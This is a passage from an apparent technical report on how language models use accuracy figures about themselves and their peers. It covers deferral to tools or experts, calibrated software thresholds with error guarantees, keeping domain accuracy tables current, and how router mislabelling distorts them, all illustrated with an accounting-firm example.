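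Suppose a model can solve 70 of 100 questions and at first answers all of them itself. After reading a sentence that casts doubt on its reliability, it calls the tool on 20. If it picks these at random, about 6 will be questions it could not have solved, so about 30% of its changes are useful. If it picks perfectly, all 20 will come from the 30 it cannot solve, and every change is useful. A model that always obeys the sentence calls the tool on all 100. Only 30% of its changes are useful, the same as with random picks, because it does not choose between questions.

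The results for individual models show that the two effects are largely unrelated. In the table, *passages* refers to questions about texts in the prompt, and *general* refers to yes-or-no questions for which the tool could search the web.

| Model and questions | Difference in tool use | Changes that suited ability | Compared with random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, passages | 14.0 points | 58.2% | +18.8 points |
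| Gemma4-31B, general | 17.3 points | 44.1% | +11.1 points |
| Gemma4-E4B, passages | 66.5 points | 29.1% | −0.4 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, general | 70.0 points | 47.7% | −1.1 points |
| GLM-Z1-9B, passages | 3.7 points | 35.9% | −2.2 points |
| Gemma4-E2B, passages | 24.2 points | 36.9% | −7.9 points |

Not every change should be expected to be useful, since no model can predict exactly which questions it will get wrong. A sensible reasoner that believed the doubtful sentence would switch to calling the tool on questions where it was already close to doing so, including some it could have solved. But the models failed to use information they had. With no sentence inserted, they called the tool more often on questions they could not solve than on questions they could, by a median of 5.6 points.

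The sentence was also the same for every question and had no basis in the model's results, so the model could reasonably have ignored it. An accuracy figure from a proper test deserves more attention, but "you answer 90% of tax questions correctly" is also the same for every tax question. If the accounting firm's model relies on that figure alone, it will defend its wrong tax answers as firmly as its right ones. To use the figure well, the model has to combine it with the information it has about the specific question.

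The source of a signal may also matter. In 16 of the 18 combinations, a first-person sentence affected tool use at least as much as one that attributed the judgement to an expert, so a figure from the deployer may influence a model less than a doubt in its own reasoning. When Saxena and Upadhyay replaced the tool with a free expert that the prompt described as always correct, models still answered 19–96% of questions themselves.

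#### Training a model to judge its own ability

In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) tried to teach models which questions they can solve. Before attempting a question, the model decides whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger system. To determine which decision was right, the researchers had the model answer each question five times. A mathematics problem counted as solvable if at least one attempt was correct, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three attempts were correct.

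Without training, the models attempted too many questions they could not solve. The researchers scored the decisions from 0 to 1, giving equal weight to questions a model could solve and questions it could not, so a model that always makes the same choice cannot score above 0.5. Six untrained models scored 0.49–0.74 on mathematics and 0.42–0.55 on science. Three of them made the same choice so often that the researchers could not calculate a second measure.

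The simplest training, in which models learned to imitate the correct decisions as labels alone, left them with an average of only about a third of their original performance in mathematics and a fifth in science. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded a model for each correct decision after it had written out its reasons, left performance intact and raised the scores to 0.75–0.89 in mathematics and 0.57–0.69 in science.

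An accuracy table can give a model its average success rate, but the model still has to work out which problems it can't solve. After training on explanations written by a stronger model, Qwen3-4B chose to solve 82.4% of the mathematics problems and could solve 81.8%, yet only 79.0% of its decisions were correct. Attempting every problem would have been the right decision 81.8% of the time. With reinforcement learning, 87.8% of its decisions were correct.

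### When one failure outweighs the record

A model with memory can also build its own record by writing notes after each task, but those notes may contain conclusions based on a single unlucky result. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested this with 11 current models and 256 invented tasks. The record in this study covers the reliability of tools, so it is only an analogy for a record of a model's own accuracy.

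Each task could be done with either of two tools. A log showed that the better tool had succeeded in 80–93% of its last few hundred runs and the worse one in 50–70%. A model read an account of a run in which the better tool had failed by chance, and wrote a lesson from it. A new session of the same model then received the log, the result of that run and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

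One more failure hardly affects a record this long. If the better tool had succeeded in 270 of 300 runs, another failure would lower its success rate from 90% to 89.7%. Yet the models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases after reading the lesson, compared with 0.4% when they read an irrelevant note instead. The new session already had all the evidence behind the lesson, so the lesson should have made no difference.

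Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool in 39.1% of cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 27.7%, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. One lesson Opus wrote described a single failure as "expected variance". Lucky successes had no comparable effect. After the worse tool succeeded by chance, the models chose it in 0.4% of cases with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note.

Some of the switches were defensible, because a recent failure can be a sign that a tool has just broken. In half of the tasks, the log included a statement that failures were independent, which ruled this out. The lesson still increased wrong choices in those tasks by about 4 percentage points, compared with 18 in the other half. The result depended on the lesson and the reported failure together. When the new session included a report that the better tool had just succeeded, the model chose the worse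 tool in only 0.2% of cases, even with the same lesson.

If the accounting firm's assistant keeps notes, a line such as "a user corrected me on home offices" could have a similar effect, even with an accuracy table in the same context. Changing the instructions for writing notes may help. When Nakayashiki told the models to judge a decision only by what was known beforehand, the rate of worse choices fell from 11.6% to 7.5%. It fell to 3.1% when the models were given the same instruction for successes and failures, and that instruction also let them write that nothing needed to change.

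## Does the way the figures are delivered matter, and do they improve decisions?

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *DecisionBench* that models were better at choosing helpers when they could look up each other's success rates than when a summary of those rates was in the system prompt, but they did not complete more tasks as a result. Other experiments suggest that software can often use such figures better than the model can, by comparing a calibrated probability with a threshold without showing the model either number.

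### Success rates for other models

Gao and colleagues tested 11 models from seven companies, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model attempted 133 GAIA questions, which call for searches and other tools, and 132 customer-service conversations from τ-bench, in which it had to follow an airline's or a retailer's rules. It also attempted 160 BFCL tasks, which require a series of correctly written function calls. Each model did every task under five conditions, for a total of 23,375 attempts.

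During a task, a model could delegate part of the work to any of the other ten models. The helper saw only the description that the first model wrote for it. To find out which models were good at what, the researchers had first run all of them on a separate fifth of the tasks. A program labelled the steps of this work with seven skills, and the pass rates went onto a card for each model. This is part of the card for Claude Opus 4.7:

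| Skill | Passed | Rank among models with a record |
|---|---|---|
| Following a company's policy | 9 of 11 (82%) | 2nd of 10 |
| Numerical computation | 27 of 34 (79%) | 3rd of 11 |
| Correctly formed tool calls | 41 of 52 (79%) | 5th of 11 |
| Keeping track of a conversation | 57 of 73 (78%) | 5th of 11 |
| Finding information | 35 of 46 (76%) | 4th of 11 |
| Handling long inputs | 12 of 22 (55%) | 2nd of 8 |

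Some of these percentages are based on very few cases. The card also lists long inputs as a weakness, although only one of the eight models did better on them. A model that needs help with a long document has to compare helpers, and seeing only the 55% would lead it to avoid one of the best.

The five conditions differed in what the cards contained and how the model received them. The last column shows how often a model that delegated chose the best peer, meaning the one with the highest pass rate on the main skill the work required. Random choice would pick the best peer about 10% of the time.

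| Condition | In the system prompt | Available through a tool | Chose the best peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | Names only | Nothing | 14.2% of 339 |
| Curated prose | Shortened prose cards | Full prose cards | 7.5% of 227 |
| Summaries by two other models | Shortened summaries | Full summaries | 15.5% of 233 |
| Statistics, preloaded | Shortened statistics cards | Full statistics cards | 20.8% of 250 |
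| Statistics, on demand | No cards | Full statistics cards | 29.5% of 122 |

The last two rows test the effect of delivery, because they differ only in whether the system prompt contained the shortened cards. Models did better without them. Gao and colleagues suggest that a ready-made list encourages a model to pick a familiar name without reading the full cards. GPT-5.5 did show such a preference, sending 19 of 52 delegations to OpenAI's only other model in the group, about 3.7 times the rate expected by chance. The shortened cards may also have been less useful because they gave three strengths and two weaknesses for each model, so the rate for the skill in question could be missing.

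The rates in the two rows are 36 of 122 (30%) and 52 of 250 (21%). If delivery had no effect and the delegations were independent, a gap at least this large would arise about 6% of the time. But the delegations were not independent, because a few combinations of model and task produced many of them, so the evidence for an effect is weaker than the 6% implies.

The difference between no information and statistics on demand is much clearer, but the cards were not the only thing that changed. Models with access to cards also read a paragraph telling them to delegate when a peer had a materially higher pass rate, and not to delegate when the gain was worth less than the cost. The models improved their score mainly by making fewer poor delegations. Delegations to the best peer fell from 48 to 36, while delegations to other peers fell from 291 to 86.

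The measure favours the statistics cards because the pass rates on those cards also determined which peer counted as best. The prose cards drew on other evidence, such as a vendor's reported score on a different test, so a model could follow one correctly and still get no credit. There was also little variety in the skills required. In the four conditions with cards, 688 of the 832 scored delegations carried the label for correctly formed tool calls, the program's default for any tool call it could not classify. The best peer was therefore usually the same model, so the score may partly measure how often the others picked it.

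#### No measurable gain in finished tasks

Providing statistics on demand had no measurable effect on average success. The success rate was 40.7% without information and 40.8% with on-demand statistics on GAIA, 69.5% and 69.4% on τ-bench, and 53.6% and 53.9% on BFCL. Over all the tasks, the 95% interval for the effect ran from a loss of 1.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.7. None of the other cards had a measurable effect either. On BFCL, a task cost 7.6 cents on average with on-demand statistics and 9.0 cents with preloaded ones.

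The results were flat partly because models rarely delegated. With statistics on demand, they delegated on about one in five GAIA questions and almost never on τ-bench, so even perfect choices of peer could have changed few outcomes. Gao and colleagues estimate, as an optimistic upper bound, that success on GAIA could have reached 67.5% if models had handed every task to the peer with the best record in that task's main skill.

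The averages also hide large differences between models. Gemini 3 Flash went from 40.6% to 57.1% on GAIA with statistics on demand, and to about 50% with statistics preloaded. Claude Sonnet 4.6 started at 31.6% and lost between 4.5 and 6.8 points with every kind of card. But the researchers ran each combination of model, condition and tasks only once, and chance alone is likely to produce some large changes among so many combinations.

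For the accounting firm, these results are a weak reason to offer the accuracy table through a tool. They concern other models' abilities, and nobody was disputing an answer. The preloaded list left out the model's own pass rates, although the model was instructed to compare itself with its peers. A model might also fail to call the tool in a dispute. The firm could avoid this by having its software insert the relevant row whenever a user objects.

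### What happens when the probabilities are exactly right

A model might fail to benefit from raw statistics because it combines them badly. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested this by doing the calculation for the models. They wrote 324 scenarios in which a model works with an imperfect partner and makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to rely on the partner, check its work or pay for a replacement. The rules state every probability and cost, so the researchers could compute the best choice exactly.

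In one scenario, a model has to complete three jobs, the first and third of type X and the second of type Y. For each job, it can use a partner for free or pay for a backup that always succeeds. The partner has a 70% chance of being good at X. If it is good, it succeeds 90% of the time, and otherwise 30%. After the first job, a software update has a 40% chance of resetting the partner's ability at X. If that happens, the partner is equally likely to be good or bad at X.

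If the partner succeeds at the first job, the chance that it was good at X rises to

(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 87.5%.

The update lowers this to 0.6 × 87.5% + 0.4 × 50% = 72.5%, which gives the partner a 73.5% chance of success at the third job. A failure there costs 12, so relying on the partner has an expected cost of 12 × 0.265 = 3.18. This is less than the 3.50 cost of the backup, so the model should rely on the partner. If the partner had failed at the first job, its chance of success at the third would be 51%, and the model should pay for the backup. The result of the Y job makes no difference in either case.

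Chu and Huang reran the models on 24 of the scenarios, adding the correct probabilities to each request. In the example, the added text implied that the partner now had a 72.5% chance of being good at X. It contained no expected costs or recommendation, so the model still had to work out what to do. The second column below covers all 324 scenarios without the added probabilities. The other columns show how adding them changed decisions in the 24 scenarios, counting only cases where a model faced the same situation and gave a valid answer in both runs.

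| Model | All three decisions best, without help | Errors repaired | Errors added | Decisions compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 1 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 2 | 1 | 67 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 2 | 0 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 4 | 3 | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 2 | 0 | 57 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 6 | 5 | 46 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 2 | 0 | 39 |

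When given the probabilities, GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six errors but got three decisions wrong that it had previously got right. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of its eight errors and made five new ones. Across all seven models, there were 18 corrections and 10 new errors in 396 decisions, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers ran each version only once, and some decisions might have changed if they had repeated the original prompt. Most decisions were right to begin with, which left little room for improvement.

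Without the added probabilities, GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at every stage in 314 of the 324 scenarios, and in all 24 of the scenarios that Chu and Huang repeated. With them, it did so in 23 of the 24. A strong current model can therefore do the whole calculation when the prompt contains all the rules, but the accounting firm's prompt would not contain them all.

#### Good estimates and poor choices

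The weaker models made many of their errors after reading the evidence correctly. Chu and Huang gave each model 36 pairs of histories that differed in some piece of evidence about the partner. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its choice in exactly the pairs where it should have, but it chose the best action for both histories in only 31 pairs. In one pair, it should have kept a basic contract after the partner succeeded and chosen a contract that paid for performance after the partner failed. Sonnet correctly chose more protection after failure than after success, but it chose too much each time, picking the performance contract after success and a more expensive guarantee after failure.

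Models also paid for checks that were not worth the price. In 32 scenarios, the best first step was to go ahead without testing either partner. Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. Of the 108 unnecessary tests the models bought, 61 could not have reduced later costs. A model given its accuracy figures might make the same mistake by sending a disputed question to an accountant when its confidence in the answer is already 99%.

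How a chance to learn was presented also mattered. In seven pairs of scenarios, a model could find out how good its partner was either through the ordinary division of work or by buying an audit. Claude Sonnet 5 never chose the informative division of work but bought the audit all seven times. Qwen3.8 27B made the best choice once with ordinary work and seven times with the audit. The two versions also differed in the timing of feedback and the available actions, but some models seem to overlook information unless the prompt presents it as a separate option.

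### Three ways to divide the work

Take the disputed tax answer from earlier, with its 53% chance of being right, and suppose that the costs of a mistake put the threshold for holding at 75%. The accounting firm could leave all, some or none of the reasoning to the model:

| Design | What the model receives | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Raw figures | The 90%, the two dispute rates and the costs | Calculate the 53% and the 75%, compare them and act |
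| Computed probability | "Your disputed answer has a 53% chance of being right. Keep it only above 75%." | Compare the two numbers and act |
| Software threshold | "Tell the user that an accountant will check this." | Follow the instruction |

Raw figures are the most flexible, because the model can adjust them to what the user wrote, but they also leave the most room for error. Models can misuse even a single signal about their reliability. In one case, a sentence expressing doubt made them call a tool more often, but they didn't direct the extra calls to the questions that needed it.

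#### When the model applies the threshold

A model given a computed probability only has to compare it with a threshold, but some models fail even at this. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt showed the model its own answer to a question, the probability that the answer was correct, and a threshold below which it should abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the models averaged 0.04. They averaged 0.18 when the prompt left out the question and answer and gave only the numbers, so having an answer in view may have made the rule harder to apply.

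Two larger models did better: Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers without a stated probability, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstentions by only 3.4 and 2.6 percentage points, respectively. A model may be able to apply a threshold but lack a usable estimate of whether its answer is correct to compare with it.

The wording of the prompt affected the small models far more than the threshold did. At a threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions, and on 91% after Moon added a line that allowed only an answer or the words "I abstain". With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. A firm that tests such a prompt should therefore vary the number as well as the wording, because a model may abstain more often without using the number at all.

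Frontier models probably apply a stated threshold better, but the evidence is limited. Moon cites a case study by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, they still gave so many wrong answers that never answering would have scored higher.

#### When software applies the threshold

The deployer can instead let the model answer, have software estimate the probability that the answer is right, and release the answer only if the estimate is high enough. *GLiDE* (2026) distinguishes this kind of deferral, which the calling software imposes after the model answers, from an "I don't know" option that a model learns to choose. An application can use both.

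*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches with Qwen3-14B on 2,000 trivia questions. The results below are averages over thresholds of 65% and 85%.

| Who applied the threshold | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model, with the threshold in its prompt | 79% | 43% |
| Software, using the model's uncorrected confidence | 71% | 36% |
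| Software, using calibrated confidence | 20% | 23% |
| Software, using a separately trained checker | 31% | 14.5% |

Moving the threshold into software made only a modest difference while the confidence figures were too high. Calibrating them on 500 other trivia questions reduced the errors much further, but at a threshold of 85% the software then released only two of 2,000 answers. The checker, a copy of the model that the researchers trained on 8,000 answers marked right or wrong, did better on both counts because it was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On a second set of questions, for which the researchers had not recalibrated the software, every method scored worse than never answering.

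Referring a few answers to a person can prevent many mistakes if the software picks them well. *HARISSA* (2026) reports a test on medical questions in which sending a person the 8.7% of answers with the lowest estimated probability removed 32% of the wrong answers, nearly four times as many as random referral would remove.

#### A threshold with a guarantee

With a software threshold, a deployer can also put a limit on the error rate. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, describes a procedure that needs 200 questions with known answers:

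1. The model answers each question and states its confidence as a whole number, which the software divides by 100.
2. The software fits a curve that converts stated confidence into the share of answers that were actually right.
3. For each possible threshold, it counts the answers that would pass and the errors among them. From these counts it calculates an upper limit on the true error rate, with an allowance for having tried many thresholds.
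4. It adopts the lowest threshold whose upper limit is within the deployer's error budget. If no threshold qualifies, a person handles every question.

The guarantee is that, with 95% probability, the error rate among the released answers is within the budget. It holds only if later questions come from the same distribution as the 200.

The upper limit makes the procedure strict. Suppose a model gets 16 of 200 answers wrong. Its observed error rate is 8%, but the 95% upper limit is about 12%, so it fails a budget of 10% even before the allowance for multiple thresholds. If it got 160 of 2,000 wrong, the observed rate would still be 8%, but the limit would be about 9% and it could pass.

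Shen tried this with 11 small open models on school science questions and on questions about common misconceptions. With an error limit of 20%, only three of the 22 combinations of model and question set qualified. With a limit of 10%, none did. The best model, Qwen2.5-14B, could answer 99.8% of the science questions automatically and got 8.1% of those wrong. It could answer 43.6% of the misconception questions automatically and got 14.2% of those wrong. In one case, the model gave a wrong answer to a legal question about domestic violence, with a stated confidence of 90%. The software converted this to 69.6%, just below the threshold of 70.2%, and referred the question to a person.

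Calibration could not make up for uninformative confidence figures. Gemma 3 12B got 89.2% of the science questions right, but it gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one only about 51% of the time, hardly better than chance. Calibration brings the figures closer to the model's actual accuracy but leaves their order unchanged, so the software still cannot use them to choose which answers to refer.

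#### Applying this to disputed answers

None of these experiments involved a user who objected, and a certificate for ordinary answers would not cover disputed ones. The firm's model might easily qualify for a 20% error budget on tax questions in general, where it is wrong 10% of the time, but 47% of its disputed answers are wrong. A threshold can fail badly on questions it wasn't set for. When Shen applied thresholds from the science questions to the misconceptions, all five models he tested exceeded the 20% budget, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. To certify the model for disputes, the firm would need about 200 disputed answers that an accountant has checked, and probably more.

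It might need that many for each domain. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) examines the same problem for software that classifies text in several languages. A single threshold was too strict for the easy languages and too lenient for the hard ones. Setting a separate threshold for each language keeps the guarantee for all of them, but it requires labelled examples in each and a way to tell which language an input is in. For the firm, that would mean one threshold for income tax and another for local planning rules.

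Referrals can also affect later cases. In *ReDAct* (2026), software passes a step of a longer task to a larger model whenever a smaller one is too uncertain. After the larger model acts, the smaller model's uncertainty at later steps shifts, so the number of referrals differs from what the researchers planned. A long argument with a user could similarly shift the confidence figures that the firm's software relies on.

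The software also can't judge the user's reasons unless the firm builds a way for it to do so. If she quotes the paragraph that allows the deduction, the 53% no longer applies to her case. The firm could apply the threshold directly to objections that give no reason, and have the model answer again whenever a user cites a rule. It would then need to calibrate the software on those second answers, because contradicting a model can lower its confidence far more than it should.

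## How is an accuracy table kept correct, and what do wrong domain labels do?

The 90% in the accounting firm's system prompt describes one model's answers to one set of questions in August 2026. It becomes less reliable when the firm changes the model or its instructions, tax law changes, or customers start asking different questions. If a router picks the row, the model can also receive a correct figure for the wrong domain.

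### Choosing and grading the test questions

vLLM Semantic Router comes with a script that produces the category scores in its configuration file. As vLLM Semantic Router's *Model Performance Evaluation* explains, the script gives each model questions from MMLU-Pro, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 14 categories, and records the share it gets right in each. The example commands use ten questions per category.

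Exam questions are convenient because they come with answers, but the firm's customers leave out facts and use the wrong terms. The firm would get a better estimate from a random sample of recent customer questions, with correct answers written by an accountant. It should run the model with the same system prompt, tools and reasoning setting that customers get. Rare subjects need extra questions, because a random sample of 400 might contain only ten about planning rules.

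A model may also have been trained on published questions. vLLM Semantic Router's bug report *Default domain classifier underperforms on unseen data* (2026) explains that the project trained the classifier that assigns its domain labels on the same 12,032 questions it used for evaluation. The classifier scored about 82% on those questions, but 78.2% on 14,042 unseen questions from the older MMLU collection.

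The firm's model answers in sentences, which are harder to grade than exam answers. A second model used as the grader will make its own mistakes. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) recommends adding an exact-match check wherever a question has a known answer, and reporting how often that check disagrees with the grading model. It also recommends setting the length limit high enough that fewer than 5% of answers are cut off, since a grader may mark an unfinished answer wrong even if the model was about to get it right.

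Leaving out failures causes the opposite error. vLLM Semantic Router's script calculates accuracy only from requests that succeeded. Suppose 20 of 100 questions time out and the model gets 72 of the other 80 right. The script would report 90% accuracy, but customers would have received a correct answer only 72% of the time.

A fault in the grading program can produce a false finding. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) asked 33 models up to 1,500 MMLU questions each and had them state their confidence from 0 to 100. The program recorded 50 whenever it could not find a confidence in a reply, which happened in 980 of GPT-oss-120B's replies. The first version of the paper therefore described that model's confidence as unusually variable and almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Without the default values, the right answer had the higher confidence in 80%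 of pairs of one right and one wrong answer, which was one of the best results in the study. Cacioli now recommends publishing how often a program used a default value.

### How many questions a row needs

One entry on the skill cards that Gao and colleagues gave their models rests on 11 attempts, of which 9 succeeded. The rate is 82%, but the usual textbook margin of error would put the true rate between 59% and 105%, which is impossible. The *Wilson interval* avoids this problem. For an observed rate *p* from *n* questions, it is

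(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 9 out of 11, this gives 0.736 ± 0.213, or about 52% to 95%.

Suppose this 82% were a model's own accuracy and an adviser with an accuracy of 70% disputed an answer. If every accuracy was equally likely before the test, 9 out of 11 implies an expected accuracy of 10/13, or 77%, so the model should hold its answer even though the interval extends below 70%. But the interval is wide, so a few more test questions could easily reverse that decision.

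Measuring an accuracy near 90% to within 5 percentage points takes about 140 questions, and halving that margin takes about 550. Ten questions are far too few. For example, a sample configuration file in vLLM Semantic Router's documentation gives the model phi4 a score of 0.8 for law and 0.2 for business. If each score came from ten questions, the intervals around them would be 49–94% and 6–51%.

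Splitting a table into narrower domains leaves fewer questions in each row, so the extra detail has to be worth the loss of precision. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) suggests that broad categories can provide much of the possible gain from choosing between models. The study gave 14 models the same 294 questions across seven types of task and three languages. Choosing the best model for each question would have produced 31 more right answers than using the best single model throughout. Choosing one model for each type of task recovered 19 of those 31. But the researchers chose those models using the same answers they used to measure the gain, so part of the 19 is probably luck.

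### Confidence by domain

The firm might want to record how often its model is right at each level of confidence in each domain. Cacioli's results suggest that this would take far more data than an accuracy table does.

He sorted the questions into six groups of 250, including applied and professional subjects (such as law, medicine and accounting), natural science, and formal reasoning. For each model and group, he calculated how often a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one. This rate measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, not how many answers were right. Averaged over the 33 models, it was 75.0% for applied subjects, 66.2% for natural science and 65.5% for formal reasoning. The applied group ranked first in all 500 reruns on resampled questions.

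The pattern for any single model was much less stable. Cacioli repeatedly split the questions at random into halves and compared each model's six scores in one half with its scores in the other. The median correlation was 0.16, where 1 means the same pattern in both halves and 0 means no relationship, but the models' overall scores had a correlation of 0.87 between halves. GLM-5's unusually high score for judging its humanities answers depended on three wrong answers.

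These results do not show that accuracy by domain is unreliable, because Cacioli did not test that. The separation score depends heavily on the number of wrong answers, which was 20 or fewer in half of the model and subject combinations, whereas accuracy uses all the questions. For example, a model that gets 230 of 250 right has an accuracy of 92%, with an interval of about 88% to 95%.

The firm's table also records few wrong answers, with 40 from 400 income tax questions and 12 from 60 pension questions. The firm can report accuracy separately for the two domains, but it should probably combine them when estimating how reliable a stated confidence of 95% is. In Cacioli's data, the applied subjects had the lowest average accuracy, at 82.8%, but the most informative confidence, so the firm should not assume that confidence is least informative where accuracy is lowest.

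### When to test again

vLLM Semantic Router recommends evaluation as a way to catch declines when models, prompts or parameters change, and its script stores results with and without step-by-step reasoning separately. Each row therefore needs a record of the model version, system prompt, tools and settings as well as the date and the number of questions.

A new model version can barely change an accuracy figure or make it useless. Cacioli's data include 1,499 questions that both Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 answered. The newer model got 37 questions right that the older one had got wrong, but 31 of its 80 errors were on questions the older one had got right. Accuracy rose only from 94.3% to 94.7%, so the old average would still have been a good guide. Between Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, accuracy rose from about 79% to 94%, and a table from the older model would have led the newer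 one to yield far too often.

Reusing the same questions makes such comparisons easier, because a harder or easier sample can't cause the difference. When Cacioli reran GLM-5 three months later with the same prompt, 98.5% of 598 questions had the same result, right or wrong, in both runs. The model's stated confidence changed more, with a correlation of 0.71 between the runs. These results cover only one model on general exam questions. In tax, the correct answers change, so the firm has to update its answer key before it reuses an old test.

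Small checks between full tests can catch a large drop in accuracy. Suppose an accountant checks ten random answers in a domain listed at 90% accuracy and finds four wrong. That result is about 22 times as likely at a true accuracy of 60% as at 90%. A sample that small would not reveal a drop from 90% to 86%.

### Would a model notice that a figure is out of date?

One experiment suggests that some models keep following a supplied statement after it stops being true. Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt (2026), in *Prompt carefully! ChatGPT displays rule-based insensitivity to contingencies*, had models play 80 rounds of rock–paper–scissors, choosing in each round whether to play against Sam or Alex. For the first 40 rounds, playing against one of them, say Sam, gave the model a 70% chance of winning, a 15% chance of a tie and a 15% chance of losing. The odds were then reversed, making Alex the better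 choice for the remaining 40 rounds.

In half the conditions, the prompt contained a rule such as "Sam is not very good at this game". The researchers also switched extended reasoning on and off. They tested GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash, all current in January 2026.

With the rule in the prompt, all four models adjusted too little to the reversal. GPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast hardly adapted, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash adapted more. Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt found that extended reasoning made a limited difference, which varied by model.

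An attentive player would have noticed quickly. If the opponent who used to lose 70% of the games now wins 70% of them, the player is about 13 times as likely to lose three in a row as before.

The rule resembles a statement like "you answer 90% of tax questions correctly", because a deployer writes both into the prompt and both can become false. But the rule contained no number, sample size or date, any of which might help a model judge whether to keep trusting it. The model also had more evidence in the game than it would in a dispute, because every round had a clear result.

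Nakayashiki's models likewise gave a written statement, in their case a lesson of their own, more weight than a longer series of results.

The firm should therefore not rely on the model to spot an outdated row. The firm's software can remove a row after a set period or when the model version changes. If rows stay in place, the prompt should include today's date next to the test date, because the model may not otherwise know how old the figure is.

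### How wrong labels change the figures

Even a correct and recent table can mislead if a router sometimes picks the wrong row. Suppose domain A makes up 80% of traffic and the model answers 95% of its questions correctly. Domain B makes up the other 20%, and the model answers 60% of those correctly. The router's classifier assigns the right label to 90% of the questions in each domain. Out of 1,000 questions:

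| | Labelled A | Labelled B |
|---|---|---|
| Really from A | 720, with 684 answered correctly | 80, with 76 answered correctly |
| Really from B | 20, with 12 answered correctly | 180, with 108 answered correctly |
| All questions with this label | 696 of 740 correct (94%) | 184 of 260 correct (71%) |

The model answers 71% of the questions labelled B correctly, although the table lists 60%. The figure for label A hardly changes. Domain A is so much larger than domain B that a 10% labelling error rate puts 80 domain A questions under label B, where they make up nearly a third of the questions. The same effect appeared in the medical test, where most positive results came from healthy women.

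The error can reverse a decision. Suppose an adviser who is right 65% of the time disputes an answer labelled B. A model that uses the 60% rate will yield, but the true rate is 71%, so it should hold. If errors are independent and there are only two possible answers, the model would be right in about 57% of such disagreements.

To fix this, the firm runs its test questions through the router, groups them by the label the router assigns, and calculates the model's accuracy in each group. The row for label B then contains 71%. The firm does not need to know which domain each question really belongs to.

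This works only if the test includes the kinds of questions the router mislabels. Those questions may be unusually hard, for example because they are vague or combine several subjects. If the model answers only 70% of the 80 mislabelled A questions correctly, accuracy for label B is 63%. A test of clear textbook questions would not show this, because the router would label nearly all of them correctly. Even with a good test, the 63% is an average over two kinds of question.

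The figures also change with traffic, even if the model and the router stay the same:

| Domain B's share of traffic | Accuracy for label A | Accuracy for label B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 84% |
| 20% | 94% | 71% |
| 50% | 92% | 64% |

Seasonal changes could have this effect on an accounting firm, whose customers ask about different things before a tax deadline than in summer. A change in traffic can also make the router's decisions worse. *LLM Router* (2026) trained routers on science and technology questions and tested them on humanities and social science. The answers from the models they chose were 0.4 to 5.7 percentage points less accurate than when the same routers were trained on the full mix. These figures measure how much the shift lowered answer accuracy, not how many labels were wrong.

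Improving the router also makes such a table out of date. If the classifier in the example became right 98.5% of the time, accuracy for label B would fall from 71% to 62%, because fewer easy A questions would be mislabeled B. The firm would have to measure the rows again even though its model had not changed.

### How often routers get the label wrong

Published error rates for domain classifiers range from almost zero to more than half, depending mainly on how closely the test resembles the classifier's training data. vLLM Semantic Router's classifier labelled 78.2% of MMLU questions correctly overall, but 94.4% in law, 53.8% in philosophy and 46.5% in business. Some of the error may come from matching MMLU's 57 subjects to the router's 14 labels. The router project also tested the classifier on 994 questions in different styles. It labelled 74.5% of exam-style questions correctly, 60.0%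 of conversational ones, and 58.0% of those on the border between domains. *When to Reason* (2025), which describes an early version of the router, reports that it was trained to recognise categories on about 12,000 academic questions.

Chen, Yang and Hayou (2026) found a more extreme case in *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs*. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to tell mathematics from code and general text, using school word problems as the mathematics examples. It recognised every new word problem as mathematics, but only 42% of competition problems. Several classifiers that used a larger model's internal activations recognised more than 90% of the competition problems.

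Narrow labels were even harder to assign correctly. RoBERTa identified the branch of mathematics correctly for about 90% of geometry questions and 52% of prealgebra questions. The firm would probably have a similar problem if it split income tax into ten topics.

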